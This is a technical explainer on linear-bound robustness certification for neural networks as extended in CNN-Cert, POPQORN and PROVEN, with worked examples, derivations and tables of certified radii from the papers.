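# Lily Weng's extensions of neural network certification: CNN-Cert, POPQORN, PROVEN and Semantify-NN

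## What a robustness certificate is and how linear bounds produce one

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's answer for a given input cannot change under any alteration from a stated set. For a network that classifies photographs, the set might contain every alteration that changes no pixel by more than some small amount. Lily Weng, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who publishes as Tsui-Wei Weng, co-wrote four papers between 2018 and 2020 that extended one way of computing such proofs, linear bounds, to new cases. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) covers convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers, and *POPQORN* covers recurrent networks, which read sequences. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) certifies that the answer holds under random noise with a stated probability rather than with certainty.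 *Semantify-NN* covers rotations and colour shifts.

### Adversarial examples and how far away they are

The demand for certificates comes from adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images that differ imperceptibly from an ordinary test image but receive a different prediction. The same altered images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that these perturbations are worst-case, meaning they are chosen to do the most damage. The standard illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to a person. The network identifies the animal correctly only in the original.

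Researchers measure the size of a change to an input with an ℓp norm. Under ℓ∞ the size is the largest change to any single pixel, under ℓ2 it is the straight-line distance, and under ℓ1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓp ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖p ≤ ε. This ball is the usual perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that a certificate must cover.

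A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. The margin is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score, and the prediction stays the same as long as its margin over every rival is positive. The minimum distortion is the size of the smallest input perturbation that changes the prediction.

In practice, people bound the minimum distortion from above and below. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction, and the size of any it finds is an upper bound, called an attack bound. A certified radius is a lower bound, a perturbation size that someone has proved too small to change the prediction.

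Attack bounds alone are weak evidence of robustness, because an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists inside the ball. Boopathy and colleagues point to defences that withstood the attacks their designers chose but failed against attacks adapted to them. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes this as the usual outcome for defences supported only by experiments. A certified radius holds against every attack in the ball, including those not yet invented. However, it covers only one input at a time and doesn't show that the original prediction was correct.

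### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Much of the early work on certification dealt with networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(y, 0), so it leaves a positive input unchanged (the unit is "on") and turns a negative input into zero (the unit is "off"). If we knew which ReLUs were on and which were off, the network would be a linear function and the minimum distortion would be easy to find, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

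Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proofs and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer. The Reluplex solver avoids many of the case splits. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, an order of magnitude larger than earlier tools could handle. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) noted in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that Reluplex could still take a few hours to verify a single input on a network of that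 size, and image classifiers are far larger.

Even approximating the minimum distortion is hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the minimum distortion on every ReLU network with n neurons. Their proof converts set cover, a classic problem that is hard to approximate, into a question about robustness. A fast method may do well on the networks people actually train, but it can't guarantee a tight limit, for all networks, on the gap between the radius it certifies and the minimum distortion.

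### From two lines per neuron to a proof

Linear-bound methods compute a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact value. If this bound is positive everywhere in the ball, so is the margin, and no input in the ball can be classified as that rival class. Only the activation functions need approximating, because they are the only nonlinear part of a plain network.

The calculation begins with each neuron's pre-activation range, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input y to its activation function that hold everywhere in the ball. In the first layer, y is a linear function of the network's input, so the range is exact. For a neuron in a later layer, one treats that neuron as the output and runs the whole procedure below on the layers before it, so the ranges are computed in order from the first layer to the last.

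The next step, linear relaxation, bounds each activation σ(y) with one line above it and one below it, both valid for l ≤ y ≤ u. A ReLU equals y when its input range is entirely positive and 0 when the range is entirely negative, so the relaxation loses precision only when the range straddles zero. In that case, the tightest single line above the ReLU joins the two ends of its graph, (u/(u − l))(y − l), and any line ay with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

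The sign of the next weight determines which of the two lines to use. A lower bound on the margin must cover the worst case, so we use the lower line for a neuron that feeds forward through a positive weight and the upper line when the weight is negative, since a larger activation then makes the margin smaller.

With the last hidden layer replaced by lines, the floor is a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, and those are themselves linear in the activations one layer earlier. Multiplying the weights together gives new combined weights, whose signs settle the choice of lines for the earlier layer. Repeating this step is called backward substitution, and it ends at the input with an inequality that holds for every x in the ball:

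margin(x) ≥ A·x + d

Here A is a list of coefficients, one per input, and d is a constant.

The worst case of a linear function over a ball has a closed form. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation δ of size at most ε can lower A·x by at most ε‖A‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm: for ℓ∞ changes it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, for ℓ2 it is ℓ2 again, and for ℓ1 it is the largest absolute coefficient. The floor over the whole ball is then

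A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖q

Some perturbation in the ball attains this value, so the last step loses nothing. All the slack comes from the lines.

The algorithm must still find the largest ε that passes. It can't use a formula, because the ranges depend on ε, the lines depend on the ranges, and A and d depend on the lines. Instead it uses bisection. It tries a value, raises ε if the lower bound is positive, lowers it if not, and repeats to a chosen tolerance. Each ε that passes has its own complete proof, so stopping the search early can give a smaller radius but never a false certificate. The smallest radius over the rival classes is safe against all of them at once.

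### A worked example

The following network is an illustration, small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs that start at (1, 0), and its margin is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

Before the inputs change, the margin is 1.5. If each input can change by up to ε, the allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball, and the pre-activations of both neurons range from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε.

Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, finds each neuron's lowest value separately and adds them up. For ε below 0.5, this gives a lower bound of 2(1 − 2ε) − 0.5, which is positive for ε below 0.375. The bound is looser than necessary because the first neuron reaches its lowest value when x₂ falls and the second when x₂ rises, which cannot happen at the same time.

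Linear bounds keep the x₂ terms. Up to ε = 0.5, both neurons are always on, so the margin is exactly 2x₁ − 0.5 and nothing needs relaxing. At ε = 0.6, each neuron's input ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, so both need relaxing. Both have output weight +1, so the lower bound on the margin uses each neuron's lower line. Each line has slope u/(u − l) = 2.2/2.4 ≈ 0.917. When the two lines are added, x₂ cancels and the sum is 1.833x₁. The bound's value at the starting point is therefore 1.833 − 0.5 = 1.333. Its coefficients are (1.833, 0), with dual norm 1.833, so the lower bound over the whole region is 1.333 − 0.6 × 1.833 ≈ 0.233. This is positive, so ε = 0.6 is certified. Repeating the calculation with ε as a variable shows that the lower bound stays positive as long as 2ε² < 1, which gives a certified radius of 0.707.

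Now let the lower line have slope 1. The floor becomes 2(1 − ε) − 0.5, positive up to 0.75.

| Method | Floor under the margin at ε = 0.6 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower line with slope u/(u − l) | 0.233 | 0.707 |
| Lower line with slope 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

No method could certify more than 0.75, since the margin is exactly zero at the point (0.25, 0). An attack that tested (0.2, 0) would yield a margin of −0.1 and therefore an attack bound of 0.8.

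### Fast-Lin and CROWN

The two slopes in the example come from two 2018 algorithms. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, handles only ReLU networks and gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). They chose equal slopes for speed, because the upper and lower bounds on an output then share all their coefficients and differ only in the constant. Kolter and Wong had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure differently, from the dual of a linear program.

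*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presented CROWN, which lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. For a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, CROWN's adaptive rule sets the lower slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. The area between the ReLU and a lower line ay is (al² + (1 − a)u²)/2, which is smallest at a = 0 or a = 1, and the rule uses the value that gives the smaller area. CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which are convex below zero and concave above it. If the range lies entirely below zero, the chord between its end points bounds the curve from above and a tangent bounds it from below. If the range lies entirely above zero, the two lines swap roles. If the range crosses zero, both lines can be tangents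 that pass through an end point.

The adaptive rule minimises an area at each neuron, which does not necessarily maximise the certified radius. A second example is the margin ReLU(x) + 0.3 with x starting at 0.1. This margin can never become negative, but the adaptive rule picks slope 1 and certifies a radius of only 0.4. Fast-Lin's slope certifies about 0.62, and slope 0 would certify any radius.

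On trained networks, the rule did give larger certified radii on average. Zhang and colleagues reused the pretrained ReLU networks, the 100 test images and the randomly drawn rival classes from the Fast-Lin experiments. The average radius rose by 19 to 21% on a four-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by 26% on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Under ℓ∞, the CIFAR-10 radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The calculation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin's.

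Researchers can measure how far such radii fall below the true minimum distortion only on toy networks, which are small enough for Reluplex to compute it exactly. On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues report an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0309 for Fast-Lin, an exact minimum distortion of 0.0777 and an attack bound of 0.0806. The certified radius was about 40% of the true value, and its looseness accounted for nearly all of the gap between certificate and attack. With a third layer added, the certified radius was about a third of the true value.

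No exact answer was available for a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Fast-Lin certified 0.0308 in 156 milliseconds per image, and a slower method based on linear programming certified 0.0339 in 20.8 seconds. An attack gave an upper bound of 0.129, so the average minimum distortion lay between 0.0339 and 0.129, a nearly fourfold range. An older lower bound, computed by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, was 0.0026. These figures are for one random rival class per image, so a radius that holds against every rival class can only be equal or smaller.

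### Weng's part

Weng was joint first author, with Huan Zhang, of the Fast-Lin and CROWN papers while she was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She had also worked on CLEVER, a robustness score that scales to large networks but only estimates the minimum distortion and does not guarantee robustness. Of the four papers that extended linear bounds, she is first author of PROVEN, second author of CNN-Cert after Akhilan Boopathy, and a co-author of the other two.

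In her doctoral thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (2020), Weng wrote that researchers had devised many attacks but had done little to develop a comprehensive measure of robustness. She wanted to quantify robustness for "both adversarial and non-adversarial input perturbations". In a university interview, UC San Diego Today's *How Trustworthy is AI?* (2025), she said that an AI system should not be sensitive to outside noise or to an adversary who tries to manipulate it. The Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *Lily Weng* page lists her as an assistant professor, and Fox's *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* (October 2026) names her as a co-leader of a project on independent evaluation of AI agents. *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning*, Weng's summary of her research for a 2024 conference talk, describes CNN-Cert as a generalisation of her earlier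 linear bounds from fully connected networks to convolutional, pooling and residual blocks.

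## Certifying convolutional and recurrent networks: CNN-Cert and POPQORN

Fast-Lin and CROWN can certify a convolutional network only if it is first converted to a fully connected one. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses those weights to compute a sum at each position. The equivalent fully connected layer needs a huge matrix of mostly zeros, with the same few weights repeated throughout. Boopathy and colleagues avoided that matrix by keeping the bounds in convolutional form.

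### Bounds that are themselves convolutions

Suppose a layer applies an activation function to its input Φ, convolves the result with a filter W and adds a constant. Once CNN-Cert has replaced each activation by its upper or lower line, the layer's output satisfies

output ≤ A ∗ Φ + B

where ∗ stands for convolution, and each entry of A is a filter weight times the slope of the chosen line. A lower bound has the same form. If an output depended on a 3-by-3 patch, so does its bound. Unlike W, A varies from position to position, because the slopes depend on each neuron's pre-activation range. Φ is in turn a convolution of the layer before, and two filters convolved together make one wider filter, so backward substitution can run all the way to the image without ever building the big matrix.

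This speeds up the calculation without changing the certified radius. On an eight-layer ReLU network, CNN-Cert ran 2.5 to 11.4 times faster than CROWN and certified the same radii to within 0.0001. For tanh networks, Boopathy and colleagues also chose tighter bounding lines than CROWN's, which raised the certified ℓ1 radius on one network from 0.0478 to 0.1719.

The CNN-Cert paper gives the running time as O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) for an image r pixels wide and a network of m layers, each with n filters of k by k weights. Certifying the equivalent fully connected network takes O(r⁶m²n³). The ratio of the two is (mk/r)⁴, so up to constants CNN-Cert is faster only while depth times filter width is less than image width. This limit arises because the combined filter widens with every layer. After m layers it spans on the order of mk pixels, and once it covers the whole image there are no zeros left to skip.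 With 3-by-3 filters and the 28-pixel-wide images of MNIST, mk reaches r at about nine layers.

### Residual blocks, normalisation and pooling

A residual block adds its input to its output through a shortcut. If W₁ is the block's first filter and A bounds its second half, the bound on the whole block is (A ∗ W₁ + I) ∗ Φ plus a constant, where Φ is the block's input and I is the identity. Adding the shortcut before taking the worst case can give a tighter bound, because the contributions of the two paths may partly cancel.

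Batch normalisation rescales values using averages recorded during training. These averages stay fixed during certification, so the layer is linear, like average pooling, and needs no relaxation.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, is harder because it is nonlinear in several inputs at once. Let input xᵢ lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, and drop any input that can never be the largest. CNN-Cert's upper bound is

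Σ (uᵢ − γ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ) + γ

where γ is the height of the bound when every input sits at its minimum. Where possible, the method picks the γ that makes the coefficients add up to 1. The lower bound is then the weighted average of the inputs with those coefficients, which can't exceed the largest input.

For two inputs, x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], the formula gives γ = 1.5 and coefficients 0.25 and 0.75. The maximum therefore lies between 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.75, a gap of 0.75 everywhere. Interval arithmetic would give only the bounds 1 and 3, a gap of 2.

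The advantage shrinks for larger windows. If n inputs share the same range, the gap is (1 − 1/n) times the width of that range, which is half the width for two inputs and three quarters for the four inputs of a 2-by-2 window.

### CNN-Cert's speed and radii

Boopathy and colleagues ran most of their tests on 10 random images per network so that the slower methods could finish. They tested two of the networks again on 100 images and got similar averages.

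CNN-Cert's largest speed-up over Fast-Lin was 17-fold, on a three-layer MNIST network. Its largest speed-up was 366-fold over Dual-LP, a slower method based on linear programming (2.33 seconds against 853). A fairer comparison is with a version of Fast-Lin that Boopathy and colleagues wrote using sparse matrices, which also skip the zeros. CNN-Cert was about 25 times faster than this version on a two-layer network, but only 1.2 times faster on an eight-layer network with five filters per layer. With 20 filters per layer, CNN-Cert took about 1.7 times as long as the sparse version.

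The gap between certificate and attack varied greatly with the architecture. These are ℓ∞ figures for MNIST networks with ReLU activations:

| Network | Certified radius | Attack bound | Attack bound ÷ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residual blocks | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 1.8 |
| 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0491 | 0.1488 | 3.0 |
| LeNet without pooling | 0.0273 | 0.1240 | 4.5 |
| 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.0147 | 0.1706 | 11.6 |
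| LeNet with pooling | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 14.2 |
| 7 layers with pooling | 0.0079 | 0.1902 | 24.1 |

LeNet is a small, classic image classifier. Boopathy and colleagues noticed that its certified radius more than doubled without pooling, and they suggested that CNN-Cert could help find more robust architectures. I'd be wary of that reading because the attack needed a larger perturbation to fool the version with pooling. The smaller certified radius with pooling may come from the loose pooling bound rather than from a more fragile network. CLEVER, the uncertified estimate, also favoured the version without pooling, but its score there (0.1261) was above the attack bound, so it was too high.

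On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of more varied photographs, the average ℓ∞ radius was 0.0003 and the calculation took about an hour and a half.

In some ℓ1 and ℓ2 tests, the global Lipschitz bound, an older and much cruder certificate that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, certified a larger radius than CNN-Cert. It takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to compute. On a four-layer network with batch normalisation, it certified an ℓ2 radius of 0.3023, against CNN-Cert's 0.0333. On a two-layer network, it certified an ℓ1 radius of 0.9868, against 0.3266. Under ℓ∞, CNN-Cert's radius was always larger. Both certificates are valid, so a user can compute both and keep the larger radius.

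### Better pooling bounds, and the limit of single-neuron relaxations

Later researchers tightened the bounds for the pooling step. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, report radii up to 253.54% larger on networks with max-pooling. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) introduced MaxLin, which minimises the highest value of the upper bound and the average error of the lower bound. It improved on the best earlier tools by up to 110.60% and ran up to 5.13 times faster.

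CNN-Cert's bounds in the two-input example could be tighter. Its upper bound reaches 3.5 when both inputs are at their highest, although the maximum never exceeds 3. The bound 0.5x₂ + 1.5 is also valid and never exceeds 3. As a lower bound, x₂ alone is below the maximum by about 0.04 on average over the two ranges, compared with 0.29 for CNN-Cert's weighted average.

Better lines can improve the bound only up to a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied the tightest convex region that can replace each activation separately. For a ReLU whose range crosses zero, this region is a triangle, bounded above by the usual line and below by the ReLU itself. They proved that no method in a large family, which includes Fast-Lin and CROWN, can give a tighter bound than these regions. CNN-Cert also relaxes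 each nonlinear operation separately, so the same limit applies to it.

Salman and colleagues then computed the ceiling for a range of ReLU networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with two hidden layers, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, a fast method failed to certify 75.85% of test images, and the optimal relaxation still failed on 65.70%. An attack produced errors on 20.37%, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that at most 48.67% were actually vulnerable. At least 17 percentage points of the optimal relaxation's failures were therefore due to the relaxation rather than the network.

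In a separate test on ten MNIST images, the certified radii for ordinarily and adversarially trained networks were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack bounds, even with the optimal relaxation. The gap was much smaller for networks trained using such a relaxation. On one of these, at a radius of 0.1, the optimal relaxation failed to certify 17.24% of images, compared with 14.45% for exact verification.

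To get past the barrier, Salman and colleagues suggested splitting the range of an undecided ReLU into cases or relaxing several neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) found another way, a stronger relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time. Its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible algorithm within the barrier. The barrier therefore applies to one type of relaxation, not to every method that handles neurons individually.

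Salman and colleagues also pointed out that loose ranges in early layers make the ranges in later layers even looser, which they expected to be a problem for very deep networks and for recurrent ones.

### Carrying bounds back through a sequence

A recurrent network reads its input one frame at a time, where a frame might be a word or a strip of an image. After each frame it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and it uses the final hidden state to classify the sequence. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first method to certify such networks.

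In the simplest design, the vanilla recurrent network, the hidden state after frame k is

a⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(W a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + V x⁽ᵏ⁾ + b)

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the frame and σ is an activation function. The same weights W and V apply at every step. Laid out in time, this is a deep network that receives a new piece of input at each layer, and ordinary lines are enough to bound it. Backward substitution starts at the last frame and replaces σ by lines, which leaves one term in that frame and one in the previous hidden state. The frame's term stays as it is, and the hidden state expands in the same way until only frames remain.

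Each frame has its own ℓp ball of radius ε, so the worst case subtracts one term of the form ε‖·‖q per frame. The user can also let a single frame vary and hold the rest fixed. This may be more useful for text, since an attacker might change only one word.

### Why gates need planes

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, are harder. They carry a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and control it with gates, which are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1:

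c⁽ᵏ⁾ = f·c⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + i·g  and  a⁽ᵏ⁾ = o·tanh(c⁽ᵏ⁾)

The forget gate f scales the old cell state, the input gate i scales the new content g, and the output gate o scales what the network passes on. Both factors in these products change with the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies a varying activation by a fixed weight. The products have the form σ(v)·z or σ(v)·tanh(z), with σ now the sigmoid. Each is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible (v, z) values, and a line in one variable can't match its shape. POPQORN bounds the surface with two planes of the form αv + βz + γ, one above and one below.

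When v and z both lie between −1 and 1, σ(v)·z ranges from −0.731 to 0.731, so constant bounds leave a gap of 1.46. The difference between σ(v)·z and 0.5z is (σ(v) − 0.5)·z, which is at most 0.231 in size because σ(v) stays within 0.231 of 0.5 and |z| ≤ 1. The planes 0.5z + 0.231 and 0.5z − 0.231 are therefore valid bounds, with a gap of 0.46. They also keep the dependence on z, which later steps can trace back to the input.

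In general, no formula gives the best planes. Ko and colleagues treat the search as a constrained optimisation problem, in which α, β and γ must keep the plane on the correct side of the surface over the whole rectangle. They solve it by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in small steps. An LSTM has three products per neuron per frame, and each needs two planes. With 32 hidden nodes and four frames, that makes up to 768 planes, which change whenever the bisection tries a new ε.

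Certifying LSTMs with POPQORN takes a lot of computation. On a server with 16 GPUs, 1,000 samples took about four hours with four frames and a day with 14. POPQORN also covers gated recurrent units, a related design with fewer gates.

### What POPQORN certified

Ko and colleagues tested 12 vanilla networks and LSTMs on MNIST images cut into frames. Some of the average ℓ∞ results were:

| Network | Frames | Hidden nodes | Certified radius | Attack bound | Attack bound ÷ radius |
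|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| Vanilla | 4 | 64 | 0.0219 | 0.2957 | 13.5 |
| Vanilla | 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.3267 | 37.6 |
| LSTM | 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| LSTM | 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

Going from 4 frames to 14 cut the certified radius by half or more, while the attack bound rose slightly. This is consistent with looseness building up from frame to frame, as Salman and colleagues had warned. The vanilla networks and the LSTMs have similar ratios, so the gates don't seem to be the main source of the looseness.

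Ko and colleagues also used the radii to study which parts of a sequence matter most. In one experiment, they separately certified each pen movement in a handwritten digit. Later movements tended to have larger radii, which they explained by noting that moving an early point shifts everything drawn after it. In a "4", the radii were small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second.

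Part of this pattern may come from loose bounds. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found smaller radii for early frames, on MNIST images. They attributed this to approximation error, because an error at the first frame passes through every later step, while an error at the last frame passes through only one. A small certified radius can thus mean that a frame is sensitive or just that it comes early. Loose bounds can't explain the whole pattern, though, since the very first point of a "1" had a fairly large radius.

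The word experiment used LSTMs that sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for. In a question about an entity, "name" was among the three words with the smallest radii, and in a question about a location, "mountain" was. These examples are suggestive, not a systematic test. The radius is a distance from the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network, so it covers a synonym only if the synonym's numbers lie within that distance.

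### Faster planes for recurrent networks

Ryou and colleagues built the verifier PROVER to replace POPQORN's plane search, which they criticised as slow and not guaranteed to find the tightest plane. Neither problem would make POPQORN unsound, because a plane that is looser than necessary still gives a valid proof as long as it never crosses the surface.

PROVER explicitly checks whether its planes cross the surface. It samples 100 points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the plane that fits most closely beneath them. This plane may cut through the surface between the samples, so PROVER calculates the exact maximum height of the plane above the surface, using the corners of the rectangle and the points where the difference between the plane and the surface has zero slope. It then shifts the plane down by that amount. It finds upper planes the same way, but shifts them up.

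A second version computes five candidate planes for each bound and learns a weighted mix of them that raises the lower bound on the margin. In a small worked example, the learned mix raised the lower bound from an inconclusive −0.11, obtained with the tightest individual planes, to 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on an LSTM with seven frames and 32 hidden nodes, using only ten images because POPQORN was slow. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii at every frame. For the first frame, the most demanding one, they took 65 and 348 seconds per image, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN. PROVER also certified speech classifiers that were too large for POPQORN. *STR-Cert* (2024), a certifier for networks that read text in images, uses PROVER's planes for its LSTM layers.

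In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) used a different method for networks that combine convolutional and recurrent layers. They perturbed the estimated motion between video frames and searched a finite grid of these perturbations. They then extended the result to perturbations between the grid points using the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change.

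Long sequences were also difficult for PROVER. When every frame could change by up to 0.01, its stronger version certified 91% of 100 correctly classified MNIST images on an LSTM with four frames, but only 63% on an LSTM of the same size with seven frames.

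## Certifying against random noise: PROVEN

CNN-Cert and POPQORN cover every input in a ball, so even one adversarial example there rules out a certificate. That standard makes sense against an attacker but can be too strict for accidental noise, such as rounding errors or background interference, which might almost never produce that one bad input. Weng and colleagues designed PROVEN for this case. It assumes that the noise follows a known probability distribution and computes a lower bound on the chance that the prediction stays the same.

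PROVEN calls this probability a confidence level, which can mislead. A 99.99% certificate proves with certainty that at most 0.01% of noise draws change the prediction. It does not protect against an attacker, who can choose the noise from that 0.01%.

To show that random noise can change predictions, Weng and colleagues added it to 100 correctly classified images per network. In one test, each pixel moved up or down by 0.2 with equal probability, with pixel values spanning a range of 1. This changed the prediction for 65% of images on a two-layer convolutional MNIST network with ReLUs and for 98% on a similar tanh network. They drew up to 300,000 noise samples, so these rates seem to count images that were misclassified at least once, not how often noise causes an error. Oddly, the tanh network's rate fell to 59% when the noise increased to 0.3.

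### Sampling and smoothing

A simpler way to study random noise is to sample it. If about 46,000 random draws all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.01%. This works for any network, but there is a small chance that the conclusion is wrong, and lower failure rates need more draws: about 4.6 trillion to show that the rate is below one in a trillion. PROVEN's formulas have no sampling error, and they take the same amount of computation for any failure rate.

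Randomized smoothing also uses noise and probabilities, but it certifies a different classifier. It replaces the original network with one that predicts whichever class the network chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The certificate then protects this noise-averaged classifier against an adversary. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network chooses a class with probability p. After an adversarial shift of ℓ2 size r, that probability is still at least

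Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. If p is 0.99, the class keeps a majority for any shift smaller than 2.33σ. The bound holds for any network architecture. PROVEN, by contrast, leaves the classifier unchanged.

### From a linear bound to a probability

Let X be the noisy input. Fast-Lin, CROWN or CNN-Cert supplies a linear function with margin(x) ≥ A·x + d for every x in the ball. Whenever this function is positive, so is the margin. If X always stays in the ball, it follows that

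P[margin(X) > 0] ≥ P[A·X + d > 0]

The right-hand side involves only a weighted sum of random numbers. With few inputs, one can compute its distribution exactly. For images, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its mean. Let μ = A·x₀ + d, the linear bound's value at the original input. If each pixel's noise is independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, then for positive μ

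P[margin(X) > 0] ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²))

Symmetry isn't strictly necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality needs only a mean of zero.

The gain over a worst-case certificate comes from noise partly cancelling across pixels. An adversary can push every pixel in the harmful direction and lower the linear function by ε‖A‖₁. Independent noise pushes some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so its typical effect is at most about ε‖A‖₂, which is often far smaller.

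Suppose all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have the same coefficient c, and that A and d stay fixed. Then ‖A‖₁ is 784c and ‖A‖₂ is 28c. The worst-case certificate allows ε up to μ/(784c). A 99.99% guarantee requires μ to be at least 4.29ε‖A‖₂, which allows ε up to about μ/(120c), or 6.5 times as much. Even a failure rate of one in a trillion would allow 3.8 times the worst-case radius. If the linear function depended on a single pixel, no noise would cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality would certify a smaller radius than the worst-case method. With equal coefficients, the 99.99% guarantee gives a larger radius only if the function depends on at least 19 pixels.

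For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the linear function is also Gaussian, with mean μ and variance s² = AΣAᵀ. It is positive with probability Φ(μ/s), so a 99.99% guarantee requires μ to be at least 3.72s. This formula allows the noise to be correlated across pixels.

Both formulas deal with one rival class at a time. The chances of failure can add up, so a 99.99% guarantee against each of nine rivals gives only a 99.91% guarantee against all of them.

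### How much PROVEN gained

PROVEN uses bisection to find the largest ε that reaches the required probability, which adds little to the cost of the worst-case calculation. The published 2019 paper reports these averages for independent, bounded noise. The fully connected networks use CROWN's adaptive ReLU bounds, and the convolutional and residual ones use CNN-Cert:

| Network | Worst-case radius | ε at 99.99% | ε at 5% | Gain at 99.99% |
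|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 250% |
| MNIST, 3 residual blocks, ReLU | 0.01751 | 0.01827 | 0.01881 | 4.3% |

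Most of these gains are far below the 6.5-fold increase in the illustration, which held A and d fixed. In a real network, the linear bounds loosen as the ball grows.

On the CIFAR-10 network, for example, lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% raises ε only from 0.00209 to 0.00210. With fixed bounds, ε could grow 13-fold, because a 5% guarantee requires μ to be only 0.32ε‖A‖₂. The obstacle must be μ, the lower bound on the margin at the original image, which falls to roughly zero as ε approaches 0.0021. At that point the linear bounds are barely tight enough to certify the prediction for the image without any noise.

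Weng and colleagues suggested that gains shrink with depth because the linear bounds become looser and the variance increases. The 5% column suggests that looser bounds are responsible, since greater variance would matter much less at such a low required probability. Tighter bounds also increased PROVEN's gain on the four-layer MNIST network, from 2.1% with Fast-Lin's bounds to 33.9% with CROWN's.

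### Which noise the certificate covers

Some of the paper's descriptions of the noise don't fit its results. Weng and colleagues write in the preprint's experiments section, and again in the published version, that the noise stays within the worst-case radius. If it did, the worst-case certificate would already guarantee the prediction with certainty, and a 99.99% guarantee would add nothing. But the Hoeffding formula uses the same ε for the noise limit and the ball, so the reported gains make sense only if the noise limit grows along with the ball.

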